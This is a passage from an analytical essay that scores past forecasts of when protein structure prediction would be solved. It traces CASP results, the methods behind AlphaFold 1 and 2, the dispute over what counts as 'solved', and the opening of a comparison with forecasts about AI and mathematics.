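AlQuraishi's larger error was in a forecast he had not written down. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he recalled that in 2018 he had expected the field to need about ten more years to get the details right. He had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2 reached that level in 2020.

| Made in | Known from | Forecast | Result in 2020 |
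|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Blog post | Mean of about 85 on hard targets in 2022, if the trend continued | Median of 87.0 on hard targets |
| May 2019 | Journal article | The same, in about 2024 | The same |
| 2018 | His memory in 2020 | Median of 70 to 90 in 2022 | Median of 92.4 on all targets |
| 2018 | His memory in 2020 | Median error of 4 Å by 2022 | 1.6 Å |
| 2018 | His memory in 2020 | Above 90 for most targets in the late 2020s | Above 90 for most targets |
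| Shortly before the 2020 results | His memory in 2020 | Median of about 80 | 92.4 |

He slightly misremembered his 2018 post. In it he gave a mean of about 85, conditional on the trend. Two years later he remembered a median between 70 and 90 and left out the condition. The difference is small, but it shows that a forecast can shift in someone's memory even when the original is easy to look up. There is no original to check the late-2020s date against.

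Still, there is little reason to think he was making his record look better than it was. When people on Twitter quoted the old post as proof that he had been right, he replied that he "most certainly had not" been. He added that in 2018 he might even have said that errors that small were impossible without simulating the molecule's physics.

Before the CASP14 results were public, he heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, and he assumed this meant a median score of about 80. The real figure, which he learned a few days later, also surprised him. Two years earlier, a few weeks before the CASP13 results came out, a leading academic researcher named Jinbo Xu had published a promising new method, and some entrants expected him to win. AlphaFold 1 came first on the hard targets instead. If specialists could not tell who was ahead a few weeks before the results, they had little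 chance of predicting years in advance when the problem would be solved.

AlQuraishi was much closer about the rest of the field. In 2018 he guessed that about half of AlphaFold 1's advantage came from simple ideas, and wrote that if so, academic groups should improve substantially "in fairly short order." Looking back in 2020, he thought the second-best group was about where he had expected the field to be in 2022. His big mistake was doubting that DeepMind would make another leap like its first.

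DeepMind's staff might have given an earlier date. By November 2020 they had been working on AlphaFold for four years, and a company is unlikely to keep a team on a problem for that long if it expects no solution until 2050. But the announcement includes no forecast from them, so we can't tell from it whether they expected to succeed by then.

### How well "decades" holds up

The difference between ten years and "decades" matters when scoring the forecast. If AlQuraishi's median in 2018 was ten years away, and the chance of success was the same every year, he gave about a 13% chance to a solution within two years. On the same assumption, a median of 20 years implies about a 7% chance. The early result would count against both forecasts, but not heavily, and would favor the ten-year forecast by only about two to one.

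AlQuraishi, however, was extending a trend, so he expected scores to climb from round to round and success to become more likely over time. A constant yearly chance does not fit that reasoning. If the chance instead starts near zero and grows steadily, a ten-year median implies only about a 3% chance of success within two years, and a 20-year median implies about 0.7%. By that standard, his private forecast was a clear miss, and a forecast of "decades" would have been much worse.

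The claim that protein scientists expected to wait decades rests on what people said in 2020 or later. The documents from before 2020 do not support it. The reviews gave no dates, the Japanese panels thought most of the important problems in the life sciences were 10 to 15 years away, and the one specialist who gave a timeframe wrote "four years" and "five years" and remembered thinking "ten".

Ramakrishnan may still have been right about many of his colleagues. Few of the biologists who measured structures had any reason to publish a date for when computers would do it for them, so there would be little record of their opinions. The specialists who enter CASP are a small and probably more hopeful group, for the same reason that people who try to build general AI tend to expect it sooner. A 2018 survey of structural biologists could have settled the matter if it had asked when half the targets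 in a CASP round would score above 90. The case is good evidence that a well-informed forecaster can be wrong by a factor of five, but without such a survey we can't learn much from it about what experts mean by "decades".

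## Whether the progress of the field gave warning

AlQuraishi's private forecast missed by several years. Without relying on a specialist's judgment, anyone could have predicted a date by extrapolating from the scores CASP had published since 1994. But that date would have depended heavily on which scores they used and when they made the prediction.

### The scores on hard targets

The early rounds brought quick gains from a very low start. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction—Round VII*, an overview of the 2006 round, describes template-free predictions as improving from near-random to quite impressive for some smaller proteins. The GDT_TS of a typical template-based model of medium difficulty had roughly doubled since 1994. But the change from one round to the next was often modest.

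Progress on the hard targets then stalled. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi plotted the average score of each round's best group on targets without a template, and the curve was basically flat for about ten years before the 2012 round. In the rounds before 2018, the winner typically scored between about 30 and 50, enough at best for a roughly correct fold. The field was still getting better at adjusting known structures, but this did not help with proteins that had no template. A model improved on the best template by more than 10% for seven targets in the 2006 round, four in 2004 and none in 2002.

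| Round | Best results on hard targets | Precision of contact predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 to about 2000 | Quick gains from near-random | Some early progress |
| About 2002 to 2012 | Almost flat | About 20% |
| 2014 (CASP11) | Slight rise | Slightly above 20% |
| 2016 (CASP12) | Large rise | 47% |
| 2018 (CASP13) | AlphaFold 1, just short of 60 | 70% |
| 2020 (CASP14) | AlphaFold 2, median of 87 | No further gain |

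The score for AlphaFold 1 comes from MobiHealthNews' *DeepMind AI's protein folding prediction achieves unprecedented accuracy*. The last column shows how well programs predict which residues touch each other. Predicting these contacts turned out to be the key to the hard targets.

The CASP organizers plotted the best model submitted by any group for each target, and their chart stayed flat for longer. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote after the 2018 round that, by this measure, most of the recent rounds before it had shown very little overall improvement. AlQuraishi, who followed the best single group, saw a substantial advance in 2016. Both can be right, because one group can raise its average by matching what different groups had previously achieved on separate targets. Someone who watched only the organizers' chart would have had no warning until December 2018.

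### Residues that mutate together

The renewed progress came from comparing related proteins. Different species carry slightly different versions of the same protein. If two residues touch in the folded chain and a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may work badly until the other becomes smaller. Over millions of years, the two positions tend to change together. A program can line up the related sequences and look for pairs of positions that vary together. Such pairs probably touch, even if they are far apart along the chain, and enough of these contacts largely determine the shape.

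Researchers first proposed this in 1994, and CASP began testing it two years later. In recent rounds, two residues have counted as touching if a particular carbon atom in one is within 8 Å of the corresponding atom in the other. The assessors consider only pairs at least 24 positions apart and take each method's most confident predictions, one for every five residues in the chain, or 30 for a protein of 150 residues. From 2000 to 2014, about 20% of these predictions were correct, even though the number of known sequences grew enormously in those years.

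The main obstacle was indirect links. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also vary together, even if they are far apart. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C. In a simple model with no direct link between A and C, their correlation will still be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A method that examines one pair at a time can easily report this as a contact. A method that fits all the pairs at once can calculate how much of the 0.64 passes through B. Here all of it does, so the method finds no direct link.

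Statistical methods of this kind raised the precision to 47%, or about 14 of the 30, in 2016. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call this increase one of the biggest improvements in any measure in any CASP round.

AlQuraishi traces the statistical idea back to work published in 1999, when researchers could test it only in simulations because they did not yet have large enough families of related sequences. The first versions that worked on real proteins appeared between 2009 and 2013. They made little difference to CASP scores in 2014 because most of that round's hard targets had few known relatives, and the methods needed at least several hundred related sequences.

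People who read the methods papers could therefore have foreseen progress several years before the scores improved, as Dill and MacCallum did in 2012. People outside the field could easily have missed the signs. AlQuraishi estimated that the 2016 advance was about as large in absolute terms as AlphaFold 1's in 2018, but it made few if any headlines.

### How AlphaFold 1 turned distances into a shape

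The next gain came from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A table of which residues touch has one row and one column for each residue, so an image-recognition network can process it as an image. Researchers trained such networks on proteins with known structures. In 2018 several groups reached a precision of about 70%, and on 10 of the 31 hard targets the best predictions were all correct.

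These networks can also estimate how far apart two residues are, which is much more informative than whether they touch. AlphaFold 1 did this for every pair. For example, its network might give a 40% chance that two residues were 8 to 9 Å apart and a 4% chance that they were 14 to 15 Å apart. DeepMind turned these probabilities into penalties, low for likely distances and high for unlikely ones. In the simplest version, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so the second distance's penalty would be about 2.3 higher than the first's. A protein of 150 residues has about 11,000 pairs, and adding up their penalties gives a single number for any shape the chain might take.

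The total score is a smooth function of the shape, so a program can start with a rough shape and keep adjusting it to lower the score, a method called gradient descent. DeepMind also corrected for the distances expected without knowing the sequence and added some standard physical terms. AlphaFold 1 could mostly keep lowering the score instead of searching through the 10³⁰⁰ shapes Levinthal had worried about, because its scoring function was made for one protein family and had its lowest point close to that family's usual shape.

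DeepMind's team began with more complicated methods, including one that assembled structures from fragments, and discovered only halfway through the 2018 round that simple minimization worked just as well. An outsider could hardly have predicted that in the spring of 2018.

The parts of AlphaFold 1 were less surprising. Jinbo Xu had also predicted distances, but his program reduced each distribution to an upper and a lower limit before building the structure. Yang Zhang's group, which came second on the hard targets, still predicted only contacts but had a much stronger program for building structures from them. AlQuraishi thought that without DeepMind the field might have combined the two approaches by 2020, and that AlphaFold 1 had in effect made both gains at once. If so, DeepMind was about two years ahead of other groups that were already developing similar methods.

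### What AlphaFold 2 changed

AlphaFold 2 was a new system rather than a larger version of AlphaFold 1. The team tried to build on the first system but eventually "hit the wall" and switched to a different approach, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a completely new model.

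Earlier methods gave the network statistics about pairs of positions in the lined-up sequences, while AlphaFold 2 works on the sequences themselves. It uses attention, an operation common in language models, in which a network learns how much weight to give each part of its input. The network can therefore give little weight to a sequence that does not belong to the family. It may also pick up patterns among three or more residues, which statistics about pairs leave out.

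The network keeps two tables, one for the related sequences and one for all pairs of residues. In each of its 48 blocks, the two tables update each other. The updates to the pair table work on groups of three residues because distances in real space have to be consistent. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, A cannot be 12 Å from C.

DeepMind also trained all the stages of AlphaFold 2 together. AlphaFold 1's network learned to predict distances, and a separate program then built the structure, so training did not use errors in the final shape to correct the network. AlphaFold 2 produces the three-dimensional positions itself. Its last stage treats each residue as a separate piece with a position and an orientation, and all the pieces start at the same point. The chain can break as they move, which lets every part of the structure improve at once. Training compares the finished structure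 with the measured one and uses the error to adjust every stage, including those that process the sequences.

The system then refines its answer by feeding its output back in. In the examples that Jumper and colleagues traced, four passes through 48 blocks gave 192 intermediate structures. The prediction for one protein of 408 residues had nearly the right shape after the first few blocks. The prediction for ORF8, a coronavirus protein of only 106 residues, went through several rearrangements and needed almost all the blocks.

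The team generated extra training data by having a first version of the network predict structures for about 350,000 sequences. They kept the highest-confidence predictions and trained a new network on these and the measured structures together. When they removed parts of the system one test at a time, they found that many parts contributed to the accuracy, so a forecaster could not have watched for a single missing advance.

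Several of the pieces existed by 2018. AlQuraishi had built one of them, which was among the first systems that could be trained as a whole from sequence to structure. He entered it in the 2018 round, where it did not do very well. In 2019 he listed such systems among the possible new approaches but noted that they could not yet compete with the best methods. He and his colleagues also spent about two years on networks that work directly on atoms in three dimensions, as the last stage of AlphaFold 2 does. Although few people were better placed to see what was coming, he still expected to wait about ten years.

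### Data, computing power and people

AlphaFold 2 depended on decades of laboratory work by other people. DeepMind put the number of known structures at about 170,000 and the number of sequences in the main public database at about 180 million. The team also compiled 2.2 billion sequences, many from DNA that researchers had collected from soil and seawater without first identifying the organisms.

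The structures known before AlphaFold 1's results came out were already enough for a better method. Jumper and colleagues trained their system only on structures released by April 30, 2018, seven months before those results. AlQuraishi had been right that new structures were not arriving any faster, but the number of known structures did not hold up progress in the last two years.

Additional sequences helped with some proteins. When the team reran the 2020 targets without its own sequence collection, the average score fell by 0.4 points. Without another large database of environmental sequences, it fell by 0.7, and without either, it fell by 6.1. Most targets' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. Accuracy is much lower when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives, but having more than about 100 adds little. A forecaster who extrapolated from the growth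 of the databases would have overestimated how much more sequences could help.

Training took a lot of computing power for a university but not for a technology company. It used 128 cores of Google's machine-learning processors, which DeepMind compared to 100 to 200 graphics processors. The first stage took about a week and the second about four more days. AlQuraishi was more puzzled by how much computing the system needed to make predictions, since one could take hours or days on 5 to 40 graphics processors. Jumper and colleagues later found that much of this computing was unnecessary. The network was about as accurate without the repeated runs they had used in the contest, and it could then predict a chain of 384 residues in about a minute on one processor.

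DeepMind may have had a greater advantage in how it organized people. It kept one team on the problem for four years, and the 2021 paper has 34 authors. In their overview of the 2020 round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues estimate that the other entrants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind. But they were divided into many small groups that competed with each other for results and grants. A forecaster who added up the field's resources would not have learned what one large team could do with a fraction of them.

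### The 2020 result

AlphaFold 2 had median scores of 92.4 on all targets and 87.0 on the hardest. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* reports that it had the best model for 88 of 97 targets. Two years earlier, AlphaFold 1 had the best model for about a third of its targets. The organizers found the CASP14 targets harder than those of the previous few rounds, although AlQuraishi had worried that they might have been easy.

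He had also wondered whether such a high median might hide some very bad predictions. Only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Three were for proteins that were part of a larger complex, and the system predicted each chain on its own. The other two structures came from nuclear magnetic resonance, a method often used on proteins in solution, where they can be floppy. For one of the two, the best predictions fit the raw measurements better than the published structure did.

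AlphaFold 2's lead over the other groups was greatest on the hard targets. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares the entries by TM-score, another measure of overall shape, which runs from 0 to 1. On the 23 hardest targets, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.84 and the group led by the biochemist David Baker averaged 0.61. On the easiest targets, Baker's group averaged 0.84, the same as AlphaFold 2 on the hardest. Over all targets, ignoring the worst 5% of each chain, Jumper and colleagues report a median error of 2.8 Å for the next-best method and 0.96 Å for AlphaFold 2, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å).

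### Where a trend line would have led

AlQuraishi extrapolated from a score of just under 60 on hard targets in 2018 to about 85 in 2022, a gain of about 13 points a round. He put AlphaFold 1's gain at about 1.8 times the recent average, so an average round would have added about 7 points. These figures are rough, but they are enough to compare the forecasts someone could have made at the end of 2018.

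| Assumed pace after 2018 | Points per round | Expected score in 2020 | Reaches 87 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the flat decade before 2012 | 0 | 59 | Never |
| Average from 2012 to 2016 | 7 | 66 | About 2026 |
| AlphaFold 1's gain repeated | 13 | 72 | Soon after 2022 |
| What happened | 28 | 87 | 2020 |

The table mixes averages with medians, so the results could easily be off by a few points. But even the fastest of the three forecasts was about 15 points too low for 2020. No earlier gain was large enough to justify a higher forecast. On the same rough figures, the best group's score rose by about 1 point in 2014, 13 in both 2016 and 2018, and 28 in 2020.

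AlphaFold 1's gain equalled nearly two rounds of average progress only because the average included 2014, when scores hardly improved. It was comparable to the gain in 2016. AlQuraishi warned readers to take the average with "a mountainful of salt" because it covered only two intervals.

A trend line was still useful at the end of 2018, because it put a solution between 2022 and 2026 if the recent gains continued. Anyone who thought a solution was decades away needed a reason to expect those gains to stop. They could have stopped, because the methods depended on families of related sequences, AlphaFold 1's approach might have been a one-time gain, and the field had previously stalled for a decade. But the organizers wrote in 2019 that the new methods had essentially solved the problem of predicting the overall fold of a single chain, provided that enough related sequences were known.

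In 2012 the same method would have given no date, because the scores were flat and a flat line never reaches 87. A forecaster with only the scores could reasonably have said that a solution was decades away. It came eight years later. In that time the record went from no warning to a fairly strong one, which left little time to change plans that assumed a long wait.

Some of the other measures were misleading. In 2008 CASP added a separate test for refinement, which means improving models that are already roughly right. The organizers believed that methods based on known sequences and structures would reach a limit, and that getting the last details right would require simulating the forces between atoms. By 2018 progress in that test had become hard to see. A forecaster who shared the organizers' belief would have concluded that accurate details were still far off. AlphaFold 2 skipped the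 refinement step, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the organizers' assumption was probably wrong.

The accuracy of contact prediction had risen before the predicted structures improved, but it stopped rising in 2020. The organizers suggest that this was because most groups had moved on to predicting distances. Anyone who used contact accuracy as an early indicator would have expected little improvement in the structures that round.

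### The other groups in 2020

AlQuraishi's forecast looks better if it applies only to DeepMind's competitors. The next-best group in 2020 had reached about the level he remembered expecting of the field in 2022. On that reading, the trend held for the existing groups but not for DeepMind, a newcomer whose progress he could not extrapolate from a single earlier result.

The same defence is harder to make for his written forecast, because it was about hard targets. John Moult told Scientific American that the best of the other teams typically scored about 75 on moderately difficult targets, where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90. They must have scored lower on the hardest ones, so they would have had to gain well over 10 points in one round to average 85 by 2022. That was possible, since the field had made similar gains twice before.

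The other groups' progress also came partly from DeepMind's work. At the 2018 meeting, the company explained AlphaFold 1 in enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results. By 2020 several had surpassed it, and automatic servers, some of them open to the public, roughly matched the best results of 2018. We can't tell how far the field would have come without DeepMind. AlQuraishi thought other groups would have found much the same improvements by combining Xu's and Zhang's methods, but nobody tested this because AlphaFold 1 had made it unnecessary.

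A trend in the best score also depends on who takes part. The same academic groups had led CASP for years, often with very similar scores, so their past results were a fair guide to their next ones. When a company with different skills joined, the old scores were no guide to how it would perform. The company's first result gave some indication, but AlQuraishi had good reason to doubt that the company would repeat the gain.

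### Whether it was a break in the trend

People who write about the risks of AI have since discussed AlphaFold 2 in a debate over whether AI advances smoothly enough to forecast. Some of them list it among the jumps that surprised people who expected smooth progress. Others can point out that AlphaFold 1 came first and that scores had been rising since 2014.

The CASP scores support the first group on the size of the step. A gain of 28 points equals about four rounds of progress at the average pace of 2012 to 2016, or eight years of progress in two. AlQuraishi compared it to reaching the image-recognition accuracy of 2020 in 2012, when deep learning first clearly beat older methods at that task. He thought the closest equivalent to that first success in protein prediction was Xu's 2016 work, which few people outside the field noticed. Yudkowsky's comparison with smoke, which people see but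 can explain away, fits the years from 2016 to 2018 well.

But accuracy was already rising before the jump, and an error of two years is small for most purposes. Someone who had planned for 2022 would have been nearly ready in 2020. By mid-2021 Baker's group had also used deep learning to reach accuracy it reported as similar to AlphaFold 2's. DeepMind had publicly outlined its method by then, so this does not show that others would have reached that accuracy as quickly without it.

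The models became useful more abruptly than their scores rose. A model that scores near 90 can replace some laboratory work, but one that scores near 60 rarely can. The biologist Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors in 2020, had spent ten years trying to work out the structure of a bacterial protein from X-ray measurements, which he could not interpret without a good first guess at the shape. With AlphaFold 2's model, his group had the structure in half an hour. A forecaster who had predicted the scores correctly would still have needed to know how accurate a model had to be to make this possible.

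## Whether the problem was solved in 2020

Scoring a forecast that scientists will solve protein folding by a given year requires a definition of "solved." In 2020, the organizers of CASP14 announced that the challenge had an AI solution. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) reports that John Moult said in his closing remarks that AlphaFold 2 had "largely solved" the protein folding problem. He also told the meeting, "This is not an end but a beginning." Within days, other scientists were objecting, more to the word "solved" than to AlphaFold 2's scores.

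### Several problems under one name

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi listed five problems that people call "protein folding", especially in the popular press. Two are predicting the shape of one domain (a compact unit of a chain) and the shape of one whole chain, which may have several domains. The other three are predicting how several chains fit together in a complex, the main shapes one protein can take, and the path a chain follows as it folds.

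Even a single item on this list needs a more exact definition. AlQuraishi asked whether a program may use related sequences, whether it must handle every unusual protein, and whether its error must be below 3 Å, 1 Å or 0.5 Å. Older statements of the problem were no clearer. For example, Science's 2005 question about predicting folding could refer to a protein's final shape or to the steps by which it folds.

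| Problem | What would count as success | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of a single chain | Models as close to the measured structure as experimental error allows | Reached for most targets |
| Shape of a complex | The right contacts between chains as well as the right chains | Leading groups accurate on just over half of targets in 2024 |
| Several shapes of one protein | An accurate model of each shape | Mostly poor in 2024 |
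| Path of folding | The right intermediate steps in the right order | Almost no method could do it in 2023 |

### Single chains

The best scores for single chains had almost stopped rising by 2024, even though entrants could by then use AlphaFold 3, a newer DeepMind system that also models DNA, RNA and small molecules. Yuan and colleagues, who assessed the single chains in the 2024 round, found that at least one group got the overall fold right for every target.

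Large targets are now the main difficulty. In their overview of that round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues counted 21 cases in which even the best model scored below 90, and only three came from targets with fewer than 500 residues. Proteins that sit in cell membranes, which Dill and colleagues had listed as a problem in 2008, scored as well as the rest over the last three rounds, though there were only 15. For three targets, an assessor could use the predictions to suggest corrections to the measured structures.

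The 2026 round, CASP17, has just ended. Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026) reports from the meeting in Rome that a team from Nankai University and a supercomputing center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single chains and immune complexes. The team ran several prediction programs and chose among the resulting models. The article gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so it does not show whether the field improved.

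### Complexes of several chains

Progress on complexes came one round later. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as successful if it scores above 0.5 on each of four measures, which all have a maximum of 1. At least one group had a successful model for 31% of the complexes in 2020 and for 90% (37 of 41) in 2022.

The problem is still open by a stricter standard that includes predicting the structures of protein complexes. In 2024 the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues call the task an unsolved challenge. On one measure of how well the chains fit together, the best group's average rose from 0.55 in 2022 to 0.59 in 2024. But the average for ColabFold, a public version of AlphaFold 2 that the assessors used as a baseline, rose by the same amount,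 from 0.43 to 0.47, which suggests that the targets had become easier. On targets of matched difficulty, the best models averaged 0.67 in 2022 and 0.72 in 2024, a difference that could easily be chance. Another test, which resampled the 2022 targets to match the difficulty of the 2024 ones, suggested a real but moderate gain.

No group correctly predicted the largest complex, which was difficult because it has 27 chains and the same two proteins touch in four different ways. Most entrants also missed the large hole in the middle of a ring-shaped bacterial enzyme, because AlphaFold tends to produce compact shapes.

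Complexes of an antibody and its target are especially hard to predict because the two did not evolve together. In most complexes the proteins did, so a program can look for paired mutations between two chains, as it does within one. On the eight antibody complexes in 2024, ColabFold averaged 0.05. The best group succeeded on more than 60% of them, mainly by using a traditional docking program, which tries many ways of fitting two shapes together.

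CASP had also made the task easier than it often is in a laboratory by telling entrants how many copies of each chain a complex contained. When the organizers withheld these numbers in 2024, many groups still worked them out for about 70% of the targets, usually from related complexes.

Biologists use these predictions anyway. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues ran AlphaFold on the proteins of 2,812 viruses and reported about 8,000 pairs that it predicted with high confidence. They sorted the contact surfaces into 1,598 groups, 471 of which resemble nothing anyone has measured. The confidence is AlphaFold's own estimate, so some of those 471 may be discoveries and others may be mistakes.

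### Small molecules and RNA

Drug designers need to know where a small molecule sits on a protein. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 placed about half of the test molecules within roughly 1 Å. Specialists usually count a placement within 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that a chemist choosing the next compound to make would be satisfied with that accuracy. The test was also fairly easy, because the proteins were well-known drug targets and the databases already held similar complexes.

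Programs were much worse at predicting how strongly the molecules bind. The best rank correlation with experiment was 0.42, which means about 71% of pairs were in the right order if no two molecules tie, compared with 50% by chance. Giving entrants the measured structures did not help.

RNA structure is harder still to predict. For most of the 42 RNA targets in 2024 that had no known relative to serve as a template, every group's models were poor, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Programs usually found the standard base pairs that hold the double-stranded parts together, but not the unusual pairs that shape the rest of the molecule. In one target with six unusual pairs, the closest model missed all six and added one that does not exist. CASP's organizers wrote in 2026 that newer claims to have solved RNA structure had not held up.

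Since that round, three newer systems, ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE, have beaten AlphaFold 3 in tests run by the software vendor Tamarind Bio, according to its blog post *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, though beating AlphaFold 3 is a lower bar than matching experiment. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that ESMFold2 has also generated an open atlas that greatly expands the number of predicted proteins.

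### Moving proteins and the path of folding

Many proteins change shape as they work. The enzyme adenylate kinase opens and closes, but AlphaFold accurately predicts only the closed form, according to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a 2026 review. CASP16 had ten targets with more than one shape, and the assessors counted five as partial successes. Only one of the five had an accurate model of a shape that nobody had seen before, and even that protein had distant relatives with known structures. For a viral spike protein that opens and closes, nearly all the models resembled the open form, even when CASP asked for both.

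Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, so a correct prediction must give a range of shapes and how common each one is. CASP16 tested such predictions on a flexible link of only six residues between two domains. Entrants could submit up to 1,000 shapes, and none of the 35 entries came close to matching both kinds of laboratory measurement.

Scientists have made the least progress on predicting the path a protein takes as it folds. *Pathfinder*, a 2023 paper that proposes a method for this, says that almost all computational methods fail to predict the path accurately. CASP has no category for this problem, so there is no equivalent of GDT_TS to measure how far away a solution is or to settle a bet on one.

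### The dispute over the word

AlQuraishi called AlphaFold 2 a solution to the core scientific problem because it could predict an ordinary single chain to within 3 or 4 Å more than 90% of the time. He thought nobody would ever handle every unusual case, so anyone who required that could never call the problem solved. Agard, Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last*, agree, and treat disordered proteins as a new frontier. Sosnick (2023), who had been one of John Jumper's doctoral advisers, wrote an article on the Lasker Award that Jumper and Demis Hassabis won for AlphaFold. He considers structure prediction "effectively solved" but the dynamics of folding still open.

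Helliwell, a crystallographer, objected in *DeepMind and CASP14* (2020) that a protein's function depends on its structure (the position of every atom), not just its fold (the course of its backbone). About a third of proteins contain metals, and AlphaFold 2 could not predict where a metal would bind. He also doubted that it could handle chains with several domains or estimate its own accuracy without a measured structure.

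Some of these points have held up better than others. AlphaFold 2 already estimated its own errors, and CASP's organizers now describe such estimates for single proteins as consistently reliable. In 2024 the assessors could score most targets as whole chains, without splitting them into domains. Helliwell's point about atoms was stronger, because with side chains included, half of AlphaFold 2's predictions in 2020 were off by more than 2.1 Å, a large error for drug design.

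Other critics say that AlphaFold looks up the answer in related sequences and known structures, while a real protein folds without them. Lupas and colleagues dismiss this as semantics, along with the objection that a solution should bring understanding. They are right for the purpose of scoring a forecast, because CASP has always let entrants use databases. But the dependence on this data also affects what the program can do. One CASP16 target was a piece cut from a longer viral protein. In the measured structure, the loose end folds back and joins a sheet, but most models showed it as a long helix, as it probably is in the full protein. A program that had fully learned the physics should have accounted for the missing part. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) also lists the effects of mutations as something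 that remains difficult to predict.

General-purpose AI systems have the same weakness. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, programs that write and run their own code, on structure prediction. The agents did reasonably well when they could use sequence and structure databases and much worse when they couldn't.

Lupas and colleagues say that DeepMind solved the problem of finding the structure of most proteins that have a fixed fold, but not the wider problem, which includes the path a protein takes as it folds and how it responds to its partners. Most scientists on either side of the debate would accept both conclusions, but they disagree about which of these should be called "the problem".

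### One forecast scored several ways

What a forecaster calls the problem makes a large difference to how accurate the forecast is judged to be. AlQuraishi remembered expecting in 2018 that most CASP targets would score above 90 in about ten years. A colleague could have given the same date, 2028, but predicted only that scientists would "solve protein folding" by then.

| Meaning of "solved" | When it happened | Error of the 2028 forecast |
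|---|---|---|
| Single chains: most targets score above 90 | 2020 | 8 years too late |
| Complexes: some group has a successful model for most targets | 2022 | 6 years too late |
| Complexes: a leading group is highly accurate on most targets | By 2024, barely | At least 4 years too late |
| Complexes: models match experiment | Not by 2024 | Not yet known |
| Mechanism: programs predict the path of folding | Still open | Not yet known |

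If the colleague's median date was 2028 and the chance of success was the same every year, the forecast implied a 13% chance of a solution by 2020, 24% by 2022 and 34% by 2024. It also implied a 57% chance that the problem would still be open in 2026. The forecast therefore looks fairly poor if "solved" refers to single chains, but unremarkable if it refers to the mechanism.

The errors that are still unknown could be small or large. In 2020, AlQuraishi thought the mechanism could take five, ten or a hundred years to work out, and five years have already passed. If it takes ten years, the 2028 forecast will have been two years too early, and if it takes a hundred, 92 years too early.

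The colleague's forecast can be judged right or wrong depending on which definition is chosen after the fact. AlQuraishi's forecast avoids this ambiguity because he had a CASP score in mind. Nobody knows which problem Ramakrishnan's "many people" were thinking of when they supposedly expected to wait for decades, and they may still be right if they meant the mechanism.

### Whether the rest was engineering

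When AlQuraishi called the remaining structure problems engineering, he was also predicting that enough effort would solve them, except perhaps for proteins that take several shapes. He described structure prediction as at the stage of "90% of the problem but 10% of the effort." He gave no date and expected some of the work to take a long time, so slow progress alone would not prove him wrong. A fairer test is whether specialists know what is missing and whether more work on it brings results.

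For complexes, the first two years supported his view. Researchers first got AlphaFold 2 to fit two proteins together by entering them as one chain with a break in it. DeepMind then retrained a similar network on complexes, and the share of targets with a successful model nearly tripled. More computing could also substitute for a new design. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found that AlphaFold 3 was slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on complexes, but the advantage disappeared when people generated a very large number of AlphaFold 2 models.

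The next two years were less encouraging, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that progress seemed "to have stalled" in 2024. That year, CASP gave entrants about 8,000 ready-made models for many of the targets. This helped some of the weaker groups but in general did not bring predictions closer to the experimental structures. Part of the problem was choosing among models, since even the group that did this best picked its own top model for only about 60% of the complexes.

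The organizers think RNA prediction is poor mainly because there are too few measured structures to learn from. The public database added only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. For small molecules, the OpenBind project aims to measure 500,000 complexes with proteins in five years. The organizers also hope to combine deep learning with older physics-based methods, which helped the best groups on antibodies and RNA. But they expect part of the improvement to come from new algorithms that they cannot yet describe, and AlQuraishi's description of a scientific problem fits that part better.

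His prediction has held up well for ordinary complexes and is unproven for antibodies. The exception he allowed for proteins with several shapes looks justified so far. OpenBind will provide a clearer test, because if the programs are limited by a lack of data, its large supply of new data should make predictions for unfamiliar drug targets much more accurate.

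## Whether forecasts about AI and mathematics repeated the error

Forecasts about AI and mathematics are much easier to score than those about protein structure prediction, for which hardly anyone wrote down a date. Between 2016 and 2025, AI researchers and other forecasters gave dates or probabilities for AI solving hard mathematical problems, and in 2026 AI solved some of the hardest. Most of these forecasts were about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one before 2026.

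### The question for AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences several times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, in which 352 researchers answered questions about 32 tasks. They expected AI to take longest to routinely prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, including choosing what to prove. Their median forecast for this task was 43 years, or about 2059. They expected AI to need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for undergraduates.

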